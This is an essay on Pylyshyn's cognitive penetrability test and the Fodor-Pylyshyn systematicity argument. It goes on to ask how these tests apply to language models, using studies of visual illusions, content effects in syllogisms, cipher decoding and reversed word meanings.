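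Participants may also simply produce the results that experimenters seem to want. Pylyshyn cites several studies of such expectation effects from 1979 to 1983, and says the effects may be a particular concern in imagery research. They differ from what he means by tacit knowledge, because a participant might simulate real scanning faithfully without knowing what the experimenter expects. When Kosslyn and colleagues asked participants whether they had guessed the hypothesis, the answers were therefore evidence about the desire to please the experimenter, but not about knowledge of how long scanning takes.

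Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning in imagery with scanning in perception. They found that the rates of scanning in the two kinds of task were highly correlated in both of their experiments, and took this as evidence that the mind represents images and perceived objects in similar ways. The result fits the picture theory well, but it also fits the idea that people imitate their own pace of looking, though they would need quite accurate tacit knowledge of that pace to do so.

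Applying the test to mental rotation has also produced conflicting results. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found that the time people take to decide whether two drawings show the same object increases linearly with the angle between them. In 1981, Pylyshyn argued that both scanning and rotation were penetrable, because changes in the instructions and the task could alter them in ways that people's beliefs and goals explain. By 2002, he described the rotation effect as robust and "probably not cognitively penetrable", but he still didn't accept that people rotate an inner picture. They might instead work on one part of the figure at a time and turn it in small steps because working memory is limited, which would take longer for larger angles whatever form the representation took.

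### Where the argument can fail

The claim that beliefs do not directly change the architecture is true by Pylyshyn's definition, so no experiment could refute it. An experiment can only show whether a particular effect changes with belief and whether the content of the belief explains the change. Attention makes this harder to judge. Suppose someone is looking at a wire-frame drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A friend tells her which corner is supposed to be nearest, and she then sees the cube that way. The hint may only have made her attend to that corner, rather than directly changing how her visual system interprets the drawing. A noise that drew her attention there might have had the same effect.

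Pylyshyn does not count shifts of attention as penetration, because they affect which information a process receives without giving it access to the content of the belief. This is reasonable, but it would be too easy to dismiss every apparent case of penetration as a shift of attention. A good experiment would direct people's attention to the same place with and without the hint. If the hint still made a difference, attention to that place couldn't explain it.

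Knowledge can also act after perception. In 1955, Bruner and Minturn showed people a "B" with gaps in it that could also be read as a "13". People who were expecting numbers reported a 13 more often. Their reports were penetrable, but this doesn't show that the shape looked different to them, since expectation could have affected how they classified what they saw. The test applies to the whole chain of processes that ends in the response, so further evidence is needed to find which part the belief affected.

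Practice also complicates the test. Pylyshyn accepts that people may acquire some of their cognitive capacity through practice, so an effect might be penetrable when someone starts to learn a skill and impenetrable once the skill is automatic. A child sounding out a word can easily stop halfway if a teacher tells her to, but a fluent adult who glances at the word can hardly help reading it. Impenetrability therefore doesn't show that an effect is innate or that it never depended on knowledge, and a result from the test applies to a particular person at a particular stage of learning.

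New information can also make someone switch to another algorithm, which is a problem for Cummins's claim that a penetrable effect cannot be incidental. An example that Pylyshyn uses for another purpose shows why. To find the fourth letter after M, people normally go through N, O and P to reach Q, and they take longer to find the eighth letter than the fourth. The extra time is incidental, because it comes from the extra steps and nobody calculates how long to take. Now suppose someone memorises the position of every letter in the alphabet. To find the eighth letter after M, she remembers that M is number 13, adds 8, and gets 21, which is U. She no longer needs more steps to find a more distant letter, so the effect disappears. New knowledge has removed it, and the content of that knowledge explains why, but the effect was still incidental to the method she used before.

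This example is consistent with Pylyshyn's own conclusion. Her architecture alone didn't produce the delay, since she has the same architecture now and the delay has gone. But the example also shows that an effect can pass the test for penetrability even if the system never computed it. The same may be true of the map experiments. Kosslyn and colleagues explained the fall in correlation from 0.97 to 0.09 by saying that people had stopped using their images, which amounts to a switch of algorithm. A similar explanation could apply to the experiments with lights and compass directions, because the effect disappeared in both.

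A more informative test would give people an instruction that should produce a specific new pattern. In the original experiment, the students scanned between each pair of locations in both directions. An experimenter could tell new participants that a headwind halves the speck's speed whenever it flies west. If westward journeys then took twice as long as eastward ones, a switch to a list of locations would not explain the difference, and the participants would very probably be using the information about the wind to set their times. They might still be moving their attention across a spatial image, but more slowly when going west.

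## Does systematic behaviour require structured representations?

In 1988, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. They argued that minds must work with something like inner sentences, which have parts that a thinker can rearrange. Their evidence was the systematicity of thought, a pattern in what people can think.

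### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. Representations made of reusable parts explain why.
3. Networks without such representations do not explain it.
4. Networks with such representations merely implement a symbolic system.

The last two steps leave the connectionist with a dilemma. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionism is either inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture or not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

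To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone who has learned only part of the phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, where a person can know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer". If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too.

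Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals are also systematic. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they expected it could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, argues that even honeybee navigation is systematic. Other philosophers deny that animals have the kind of systematicity that "John loves Mary" illustrates. But Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, points out that the argument requires only that systematicity be an important feature of thought that a theory has to explain, not that all thought be systematic.

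The second step is to propose an explanation. Suppose a mind has symbols for "John", "the girl" and "loves", and a rule that allows either of the first two symbols on either side of the third. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" then come from the same parts and the same rule, so a mind that can form one can form the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas apply the same idea to inference. A mind can get from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" to "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing the symbol for Ann, and the same replacement works for anyone else in Ann's place.

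A network with one unit for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved illustrates the third step. When both are active, the network represents that John loves the girl. To represent that the girl loves John, it needs units for the-girl-as-lover and John-as-loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that these have no more connection with the first pair than with a unit for "has a handle". An engineer could include all four units or just as easily leave two out.

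The fourth step depends on the difference between a program and the machine that runs it. A word processor runs on transistors, but its program explains how it checks spelling. Similarly, Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could store symbols and combine them by rules, but they would regard that network as the hardware of a symbolic mind. The symbols and rules would still explain the mind's systematicity.

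So the argument allows that a network can behave systematically. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fodor and his co-author Brian McLaughlin complained that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks. Their complaint would stand even if a network passed every behavioural test, because they wanted to know why systems of its kind pass.

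### What a complete list leaves unexplained

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, which helps show what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for. A mind that stores whole sentences as a list can have aRb and lack some of the others. Eight possible lists include aRb, and only one of them contains all four sentences. But if a mind has aRb because it has a, b, R and a rule that allows either name in either place, it has all four.

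Suppose someone examines a hundred minds and finds all four sentences in each. We should expect this if the minds combine names by a rule. It could also happen if they use lists, but then we need a further reason why none of the lists has a gap.

That reason could lie outside the minds. A printer might have produced every combination of the two names and given each mind a full set of cards. Each mind would then use a list, and only the printer would have combined a name with R. So complete lists are good evidence that something combined the parts, but they don't show that each mind does so whenever it handles a sentence. Similarly, the people who wrote a language model's training text had already done a great deal of combining.

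### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that stores whole conversations. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists every one in which one side's remarks are sensible. To keep that side's replies consistent, the programmers might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.

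When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the user answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. In another version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, one reply to each possible response to that, and so on. The conversations then form a tree, and the machine just follows the branch that matches what the user types.

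Nobody could build this machine. If users had only a hundred possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would produce 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, different conversations. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the view that the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence. The machine has that capacity, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of for that conversation.

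Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, don't count as intelligent. He allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours.

Whether or not the machine is intelligent, it would behave systematically. It would reply sensibly to "John loves Mary" and to "Mary loves John", because the programmers had stored conversations containing each sentence. But if someone erased every conversation that contained "Mary loves John", its replies to "John loves Mary" in the remaining conversations would be as good as before. The search procedure works equally well whether the set of conversations is complete or full of gaps, so it can't explain why the set is complete.

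### Looking for a common cause

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a criterion that separates a list like this from a system that has a rule. He calls a process causally systematic if abilities that fit a common pattern also have a common cause inside the system. In the four-sentence language, aRa, aRb and bRa all contain a. If a mind has one internal state that stands for a, that state helps produce all three abilities, and damage to it would leave only bRb. On a list, each sentence has its own entry, so erasing aRb need not affect the other two sentences that contain a.

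The common cause has to match the pattern. A list also has a search procedure that all four sentences depend on, but damaging it would affect bRb as much as the others, so the damage would be no evidence of a state for a. With this restriction, Davies's criterion makes clear what it means for a system to have a rule, without requiring anything inside the system to look like a written sentence.

But the criterion seems to give the wrong result for distributed networks, in which many units together represent each thing and the same connections help to process everything. Such a network may have no single part that underlies only the abilities involving *a*. It would then fail the test and be classed with lookup tables, even though the two are very different inside. A table's entries are independent of one another, whereas changing one connection in a distributed network may slightly affect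 everything it does.

If we loosened the criterion so that the same set of connections could count as the common basis of many abilities, almost any network would pass, because everything a network does depends on its connections. A better criterion would have to identify what the abilities involving *a* have in common, even when no unit is reserved for *a*.

### Roles and fillers

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionism has no place for structure, because connectionists had already made many attempts to represent it in networks. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed one method in detail, which represents a sentence by combining "fillers", such as John and Mary, with "roles", such as lover and loved.

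Suppose the network represents John by the numbers (1, 2), Mary by (3, 1), the role of lover by (1, 1) and the role of loved by (1, −1). To make John the lover, it multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). This operation is called a tensor product. The network does the same for Mary and the role of loved, then adds the two results. The verb works in a similar way, but we leave it out here.

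| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | John: 1, 1, 2, 2 | Mary: 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Loved | Mary: 3, −3, 1, −1 | John: 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Total | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The network keeps only the totals. No single number in them stands for John, and both totals start with 4, but the network can still recover John and Mary. To find the lover, it adds the first two numbers and halves the result, then does the same with the last two. The total for "John loves Mary" gives 1 and 2, which is John, and the total for "Mary loves John" gives 3 and 1, which is Mary. To find the loved one, the network subtracts the second number of each pair from the first and halves the result.

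Tetzlaff argues that this kind of representation cannot explain systematicity. In a symbolic system, the symbol for John is present whenever the system represents that John loves Mary, so a process can respond to that symbol. In Smolensky's totals, the numbers for John have merged with those for Mary. The philosopher Tim van Gelder held that the parts don't have to be present in the whole. According to Martínez-Manrique, he thought general and reliable ways of building the whole from its parts and recovering them were enough, and called this functional compositionality.

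The example gives van Gelder some support. The same arithmetic finds the lover whoever it is, so later stages of the network can use that information without a special unit for John. If all the network's answers about who loves whom go through this arithmetic, then it is a common cause of the kind Davies required. But a later stage could instead have a separate response to each total, such as one for 4, −2, 3, 1 and another for 4, 2, 3, −1, and so use the totals as entries on a list. We therefore need to know what the rest of the network does with the totals before we can say that the network computes with the parts.

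If the network does compute with the parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it implements a symbolic system. That would disappoint a connectionist who wanted an alternative to symbols. It matters much less to someone who wants to know whether the network has structured internal computation, because the answer is yes whether or not we call the system symbolic.

### Codes and gaps

Cummins and colleagues, in *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain*, argue that any complete scheme of representation, symbolic or not, can explain systematicity. They favour what they call structured encodings. A number code shows how a representation can preserve a sentence's structure without containing its parts. Each name has a number, 1 for a and 2 for b. The code for a sentence is 2 raised to the power of the first name's number, multiplied by 3 raised to the power of the second name's number.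 The code for aRb is therefore 2¹ × 3², or 18, and for bRa it is 2² × 3¹, or 12. The number 18 doesn't contain a symbol for a, but anyone who knows the code can factorise it to find out which name came first.

Fodor and his allies could reply that the explanation is unprincipled, because whoever designed the code could have left out 12. Cummins and colleagues think this reply commits Fodor and his allies to different kinds of representation for different subjects. Suppose that anyone who can imagine a cup to the left of a plate can also imagine the plate to the left of the cup. A picture-like representation explains this easily, because its parts can swap places. The parts of a sentence aren't laid out like the cup and the plate, so the sentence only encodes their positions, much as 18 encodes aRb. If encodings are unprincipled, inner sentences can't give a principled explanation of how people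 think about space.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa went further and argued that symbolic theories don't give a principled explanation even for sentences. Eponon and colleagues describe his example, a machine that has symbols for John, Mary, Jane and several verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names swapped. The machine builds its sentences from parts, and their meanings depend on the parts and how they combine, yet it can't represent that Mary loves John. A simple rule that names must appear in the order John, Mary, Jane would produce this result.

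Aizawa compares the symbolic theorist to Ptolemy, who thought that the Sun and the planets went round the Earth. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy could explain this only by adding the assumption that their main circles kept in line with the Sun. Copernicus didn't need to add anything, because in his system both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does and so can never appear opposite it. A symbolic theorist who adds the assumption that the rules have no gaps is in Ptolemy's position, as is a connectionist who adds the assumption that the network is one of the systematic ones.

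If a machine has a grammar that can build sentences out of other sentences, it can represent the negation of any sentence it can represent, and the negation of that. But this doesn't guarantee that a machine that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John".

Goodale and Mascarenhas allow for cases like Aizawa's by saying that symbolic systems are systematic "by default" and that gaps require more complicated rules. Martínez-Manrique likewise thinks the symbolic explanation is more robust than its rivals, even if systematicity doesn't strictly follow from it. This seems right about the four-sentence language, where it takes extra work to create a gap with a rule or to avoid one with a list. But adding a gap to a rule may take little extra work. An animal that only needs to know which of its companions rank above which others might do very well with a rule like the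 one about John, Mary and Jane.

Aizawa's machine also shows that a system can fail a test of systematic behaviour even if it has structured representations. The machine combines separate symbols, but a further rule restricts how it can combine them, so it writes nothing when asked for "Mary loves John". An observer who saw only this failure might wrongly conclude that the machine stores whole sentences.

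### Which sentences are variants?

Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, denies that language is systematic. A language is usually defined as systematic if words of the same grammatical category can replace one another in any sentence, but English has many exceptions. We say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", though both verbs take an object. We say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book".

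Dividing words into finer categories could save the definition, but Johnson thinks this would hide real patterns. We can say "the meat boiled" but not "Mary boiled" to mean that she boiled something. We can say "Mary ate" but not "the meat ate". "Cook" works both ways, as in "the meat cooked" and "Mary cooked". Three separate categories would fit these facts, but two overlapping categories would also explain why "cook" resembles "boil" in one respect and "eat" in another.

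If we keep dividing words into categories until all the members of each category behave alike, every language becomes systematic by definition, and there is no point in testing whether a network's language is systematic. Johnson imagines a network that accepts "John loves Sue" and rejects "Sue loves John". We could still call its language perfectly systematic by saying that it puts John and Sue in different categories.

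Johnson's examples show that grammar is less regular than many philosophers assumed, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were mainly interested in what people can understand and think. Anyone who hears "Alice described Martha the book" knows roughly what it means. Johnson says that the ungrammatical "the child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning. So people can often understand variants their grammar excludes, which suggests that their understanding is more systematic than their grammar.

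He also questions whether imagination is systematic. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts that he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box. We could reply that a box and a sphere of the same size can exchange places, but that reply requires us to specify which objects count. Experimenters must also specify this, and they should do so before they see the results. Invented languages make this easier. In Lake and Baroni's language, the designers made "zup" and "dax" both colour words, and the rules determine which exchanges should work.

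### Is systematicity computed or incidental?

Johnson concludes that systematicity is "at best a by-product" of grammar and vocabulary, and that we would learn more by studying those directly. But an observer who can't do that may find the by-product very useful. M2's response times, for example, were evidence of repeated addition because they were a by-product of it.

If a mind has a, b, R and a rule for combining them, its systematicity is a side effect. The mind uses the same rule to handle aRb and bRa, and no step checks whether its abilities form a complete set. An observer who knew that a system's systematicity arose this way could rule out a plain list. She couldn't tell whether the system used written symbols, Smolensky's totals or the number code, because a rule that combines names could work with any of them.

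Systematicity could also be a computed effect. Suppose a mind stores a list of whole sentences but has an extra routine for filling gaps. When it learns aRb, the routine separates the names, puts them in every possible order and adds the missing sentences to the list. From then on, the mind looks up each sentence as a whole. The routine must represent a and b separately, so this mind does some structured computation. But an observer who concluded that it analyses a sentence every time it uses one would be making the same mistake as someone who times M3 and concludes that it adds repeatedly.

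Teaching this mind a new name might not distinguish it from a mind with a rule, because after learning cRa it would also soon have aRc, cRb and the rest. Disabling the gap-filling routine would be a better test. The mind would keep all its old sentences but could no longer use a new name in other combinations. In a mind that uses one rule for both old and new sentences, disabling that rule would affect both.

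Block's machine behaves systematically because its programmers deliberately made its collection of stored conversations complete. Its search procedure doesn't calculate which conversations are missing or add them. Teaching the machine a new name wouldn't reveal this, because the stored conversations cover everything a person could type in an hour, including made-up words. A conversation longer than an hour would reveal it, since the machine would have nothing stored to continue with. But Block points out that the programmers could in principle have prepared it for a test of any given length.

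## Applying the penetrability test to language models

Pylyshyn's test is whether an effect changes, in a way that makes sense, with what a person believes or wants. Before using it on a language model, we have to decide which parts of the model correspond to a person's beliefs and which to her architecture.

### Two ways to draw the line

Some parts of a model are clearly architecture. Its designers choose the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the number of layers. They also choose the attention pattern, which determines which other tokens each token can take information from. Nothing a user types changes them. The context just as clearly counts as belief. If a user writes that her sister is called Ann, the model can use the name in its next reply, but the information is gone once she starts a new conversation.

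It is harder to say whether the weights count as architecture. They stay fixed while people use the model, as the number of layers does, but they also hold most of what the model knows. A model can answer that Paris is the capital of France even when nothing in the context says so. Training a model on new facts changes its weights, whereas on Pylyshyn's definition new knowledge doesn't directly change the architecture.

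We could define the architecture narrowly, as the design alone. The weights and the context would then both count as knowledge. Or we could define it broadly, as everything that stays fixed during use. The weights would then be part of the architecture, and only the context could play the role of belief.

Suppose a model has to judge this argument: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The argument is valid as long as there are any canines, because each of them would be both a dog and a cat. But the model calls it invalid, and no instruction changes its answer. On the wide line, this error is impenetrable. On the narrow line, we also have to ask what would happen if the model had learned different facts. If we trained a copy on text about a world where some dogs are cats, and the copy accepted the argument, the error would depend on stored knowledge in a way that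 the content explains, so it would be penetrable on the narrow line.

Drawing the line narrowly, so that everything learned counts as knowledge rather than architecture, is closer to how Pylyshyn treats people. A woman who can't stop believing that dogs aren't cats still has a belief, and that belief isn't part of her architecture. But weights hold procedures as well as facts. For example, training produced whatever carries out the "blicket" operation in Lake and Baroni's network. If learned procedures also count as knowledge, very little is left in the architecture except arithmetic on lists of numbers, and nearly every interesting effect will turn out to be penetrable.

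Neither line seems right for all purposes. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes comparing people and AI systems by their algorithms, since a transformer and a brain have different architectures and the comparison doesn't need them to match. That suits the question of structured computation, which is also about algorithms. But anyone who calls an effect in a language model architectural still has to say which line they are using. Most of the experiments below change only the prompt, so they can show at most that an effect is impenetrable on the wide line, not whether it comes from the design or from the weights.

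### Visual illusions

Few studies explicitly apply the penetrability test to AI models. The clearest is Watanabe's *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), which uses pictures in an experiment built around the idea that an illusion persists even when the viewer knows the truth. *IllusionVQA* (2024), a set of illusions for testing models that take both images and text, defines impenetrability only as background in an appendix.

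He drew 300 new images based on 25 classical illusions. In some, he reversed the elements that cause the illusion, and in others he removed those elements. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the arrowheads could make either line look longer, or they could be missing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models from 2026, answered a question about each image under eight kinds of instruction, with their reasoning mode on and off.

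Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line is actually longer, or the equivalent for another figure. The illusory answers returned when the question was which line looks longer. They remained common when the prompt named the illusion. Even when it stated that the lines were equal, the models gave the illusory answer between 71% and 89% of the time.

These percentages are partly due to the wording, because "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a line. Watanabe therefore took only the answers in which the model picked a side and counted how many matched the side that the illusion favours. A model that always said "top" would score 50%, because the reversed images swap the sides. After the prompt stated the truth, Sonnet scored 85% with reasoning on, while Haiku scored only 55% with reasoning off.

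This looks like the human pattern, but a model could produce it from knowledge of the illusion alone. The question is about how the figure looks, so the fact that the lines are equal is no reason to change the answer. Someone who had only read about the illusion would say that the top line looks longer, and would say so again after hearing that the lines are equal. If she had also read which way the arrowheads have to point, she would change her answer correctly when they were reversed. Watanabe accepts that his data can't rule out that the models learned how people describe such figures.

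The models certainly rely on recognition in some cases. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed models pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as circles that really do differ in size, and many models called them illusions. Watanabe found something similar with the Kanizsa figure, in which people see a triangle that isn't there. The models reported a triangle at least 90% of the time even when he turned the surrounding shapes outwards, which removes the illusion for people.

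A better test would use an unfamiliar figure and ask a factual question about it. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) did both in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. Their picture has a short sloping line at the lower left and eleven dots down the right-hand edge. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot. On average, the 131 people in the study placed it at dot 4.65, counting from the top. Five models also placed it too low, naming the top dot in only 2 of their 299 answers.

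The researchers then varied the prompt. With the basic question, the average answer was dot 5.45. It hardly changed when they named the illusion, asked for an answer based only on the geometry, or required step-by-step visual reasoning. They also tried 390 irrelevant descriptions of the observer, such as a sniper or an octopus, but these brought the average no closer to the top dot. When the prompt gave the correct answer, the average moved to 1.35.

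That last change doesn't show that the information reached whatever process extends the line, since the model could have repeated the answer in the prompt. The failures also don't show much about impenetrability, because naming the illusion doesn't identify the correct dot, and asking the model to ignore prior knowledge only helps if it can do so.

The bias may also come from guessing near the middle of the row. The correct dot is at the end, so a model that guesses this way will make the same kind of error as people do. On the study's scale, the top dot is 0, the middle dot is 5 and the bottom dot is 10. Three of the five models averaged between 4.9 and 5.2. Guessing near the middle wouldn't explain GPT-5.5 Instant, which averaged 7.78. In one of the other models, the researchers could read the correct dot from the output of the image-processing part to within about 0.7 of a dot. That model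 therefore had the information, though its later stages may not have been able to use it. Watanabe and colleagues recommend putting the correct dot in the middle in future experiments, which would help to show whether the errors come from guessing.

### Believable conclusions

The best-studied candidate in text is the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

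In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 three kinds of newly written problems. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, believability made no detectable difference to accuracy. On syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises, people and all the models did better when the conclusion's validity matched its believability.

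The third kind was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. People usually find a rule about the drinking age easier than one about letters and numbers. The models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was statistically clear in only three of the five.

Changing the prompt did not easily remove these effects. Leaving out the instructions before the question hardly changed the results, and adding worked examples improved accuracy slightly without eliminating them. Asking large models to write out their reasoning sometimes helped, especially when the examples demonstrated exactly the kind of reasoning the problem needed.

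Those models are now old, but the effect also appears in newer ones. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families on syllogisms with true or false conclusions. Here is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first:

| Argument | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
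|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |

The content effect is the average of two benefits, that of a believable conclusion when the argument is valid and that of an unbelievable conclusion when it is invalid. For direct answers, these were 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so the effect was 34.8 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 1 means that belief alone decides the answer. With written reasoning, the effect fell to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, written reasoning reduced it from 0.213 to 0.014.

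Written reasoning therefore removes most of the effect, but this doesn't make the effect penetrable in Pylyshyn's sense. A request to reason step by step contains no information about dogs or cats. It makes the model write intermediate steps, which let it reach its answer by a different method, as the person who memorises the position of every letter does.

There is some evidence that the source of the effect remains. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models' internal states differ between "valid" and "invalid" in much the same way as they differ between "true" and "false", and that this similarity didn't change significantly when the models wrote out their reasoning. The models may still have been inclined to confuse truth with validity, even though the written steps usually led them to the right answer.

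To test for penetrability, an experimenter could change which conclusions are believable, for example with a prompt describing a planet where some dogs are cats. If the bias depends on beliefs that the context can change, the model should accept arguments with the conclusion "some dogs are cats" more often, and those with the conclusion "no dogs are cats" less often, whether or not the arguments are valid. If the model could answer simple questions about the planet but its bias still followed the facts about real animals, the new information would not be affecting the process that produces the bias.

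Changing the weights can also reduce the effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues mention earlier work that did this by training models on arguments with made-up words. This isn't good evidence of penetrability on either line, even the narrow one, where a change in what the model knows would count. A model learns nothing about dogs or cats from made-up words, so this training is more like the practice that makes a skill automatic than like learning a fact.

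### Improbable answers

People often use "valid" to mean "true", so a syllogism leaves much more room for misunderstanding than a shift cipher. To encode "stay" with a shift of three, we move each letter three places along the alphabet and get "vwdb". To decode it, we move each letter back. The rule works equally well whether or not the result is a word.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT models on these ciphers in 2023, in *Embers of Autoregression*. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that the task is useful because a shift's difficulty isn't correlated with its frequency in ordinary text. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and shifts of one and three are common in tutorials. The experimenter can also choose any string as the answer, probable or improbable.

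*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested the ciphers on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was a very probable string, but only 47% when it was a very improbable one. Its accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer when it translated from Pig Latin, reversed lists of words, or swapped certain words with the words before them.

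Extra reasoning therefore didn't remove this effect, at least in o1. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. If a newer model decoded every message correctly, accuracy alone couldn't show whether probable answers were still easier for it to produce.

The effect may also be more sensible than it looks. Most messages that people encode mean something, so a decoder that gets "stax" might reasonably treat it as a slip and answer "stay". An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the messages are random letters. If its accuracy on improbable messages then rose to match its accuracy on probable ones, the information would have changed its expectations in a way that makes sense. Asking the model to be more careful might also raise accuracy, but we would learn less from that, because the request contains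 no information about which messages are likely.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task puts the instruction in conflict with what the model learned in training. In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 35, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones. We write 3, carry 1, and get 63, whereas the answer in base 10 is 62.

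Suppose we ask a model to add 27 and 35 in base 9. If it answers 62, it has probably not used base 9. If it answers 53, it seems to have used base 9 without carrying the 1. We could also ask which number follows 18 in base 9. If the model correctly answers 20 but still gives 62 for the sum, it has taken in part of the instruction without applying it to the addition.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a similar conflict between the usual meanings of words and new ones. The experiments covered 11 versions of open models with about one to nine billion weights. In one condition, a word took on the opposite of its usual meaning, as if "hot" now meant "cold". The usual meaning interfered in all 11 versions. Reversing meanings caused the least interference, 1.16 on a logarithmic scale of probability, and three other kinds of conflict caused two to four times as much. The amount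 of interference varied with the prompt, but no prompt eliminated it.

These measurements concern the probabilities of answers, so a model could show interference and still give the right answer. If the old meaning lowered the probability of the correct word from 95% to 85%, the model would still usually choose it. The result shows that the stored meaning still has an influence, not that the model can't use the new one.

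People behave similarly in the Stroop task, where they name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, because they can't help reading it. This doesn't show that they lack separate representations of the ink colour and the word.

### What a prompt changes

An experimenter can tell a person that two lines are equal without changing the picture. In a language model, instructions and problems are tokens in the same context, and adding tokens can alter what the model computes for every token after them. An extra sentence might therefore change an answer because of its length, its position or one word's association with a particular answer, rather than because of what the sentence says. To rule this out, experimenters can compare the effects of several paraphrases of the sentence with the effect of irrelevant text of about the same length.

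Experimenters can also mistake a model's misunderstanding of the question for impenetrability. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a Stroop task in which models were asked "What color is the word in this image?" If the word "red" appears in blue ink, the question could refer to the colour of the ink or the colour the word names. A model that answers "red" might be unable to ignore the word, or it might have understood the question to be about the colour the word names. Interference in one model persisted under two clearer instructions, but the amount depended on how specific the instruction was.

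The following table lists what each kind of result can support:

| Result | What we can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The effect changes as the new information predicts, and irrelevant text doesn't change it | The design and weights alone don't produce the effect | Whether the model calculates the effect |
| The effect disappears when the model writes out its reasoning | Written reasoning gives the model another way to reach the answer | Whether the source of the effect is still there |
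| The effect persists, and the model shows elsewhere that it understood the information | This information doesn't control the effect in this task | Whether other information would, and whether the effect comes from the design or the weights |
| The effect persists, but nobody checked whether the model understood | Very little | Whether the model misunderstood the prompt or couldn't follow it |
| Accuracy rises with the frequency of the words or the probability of the answer | What the model learned about frequency influences its answers | Whether the model also uses a general rule |

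### Rules combined with expectations

Pavlick argues in *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* that a system can have a general rule and still do better on common items than on rare ones, because a symbolic system can use probabilities too. On this view, an effect of frequency is not necessarily evidence against the rule.

Suppose a decoder applies the right shift to each letter but sometimes misreads the message. Its reading favours "stax" over "stay" by four to one, but "stay" is a thousand times as common. When the decoder combines these odds, it favours "stay" by 250 to one. This decoder represents letters separately and applies the same rule to all of them, but it will still get many improbable messages wrong.

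Content effects can arise in a similar way. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates arguments into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, which follows the same rules whatever the words mean. But if the translator tended to misread unbelievable premises, the system would be less accurate on arguments that contained them. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Kim and colleagues that language models learn content-independent reasoning mechanisms, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

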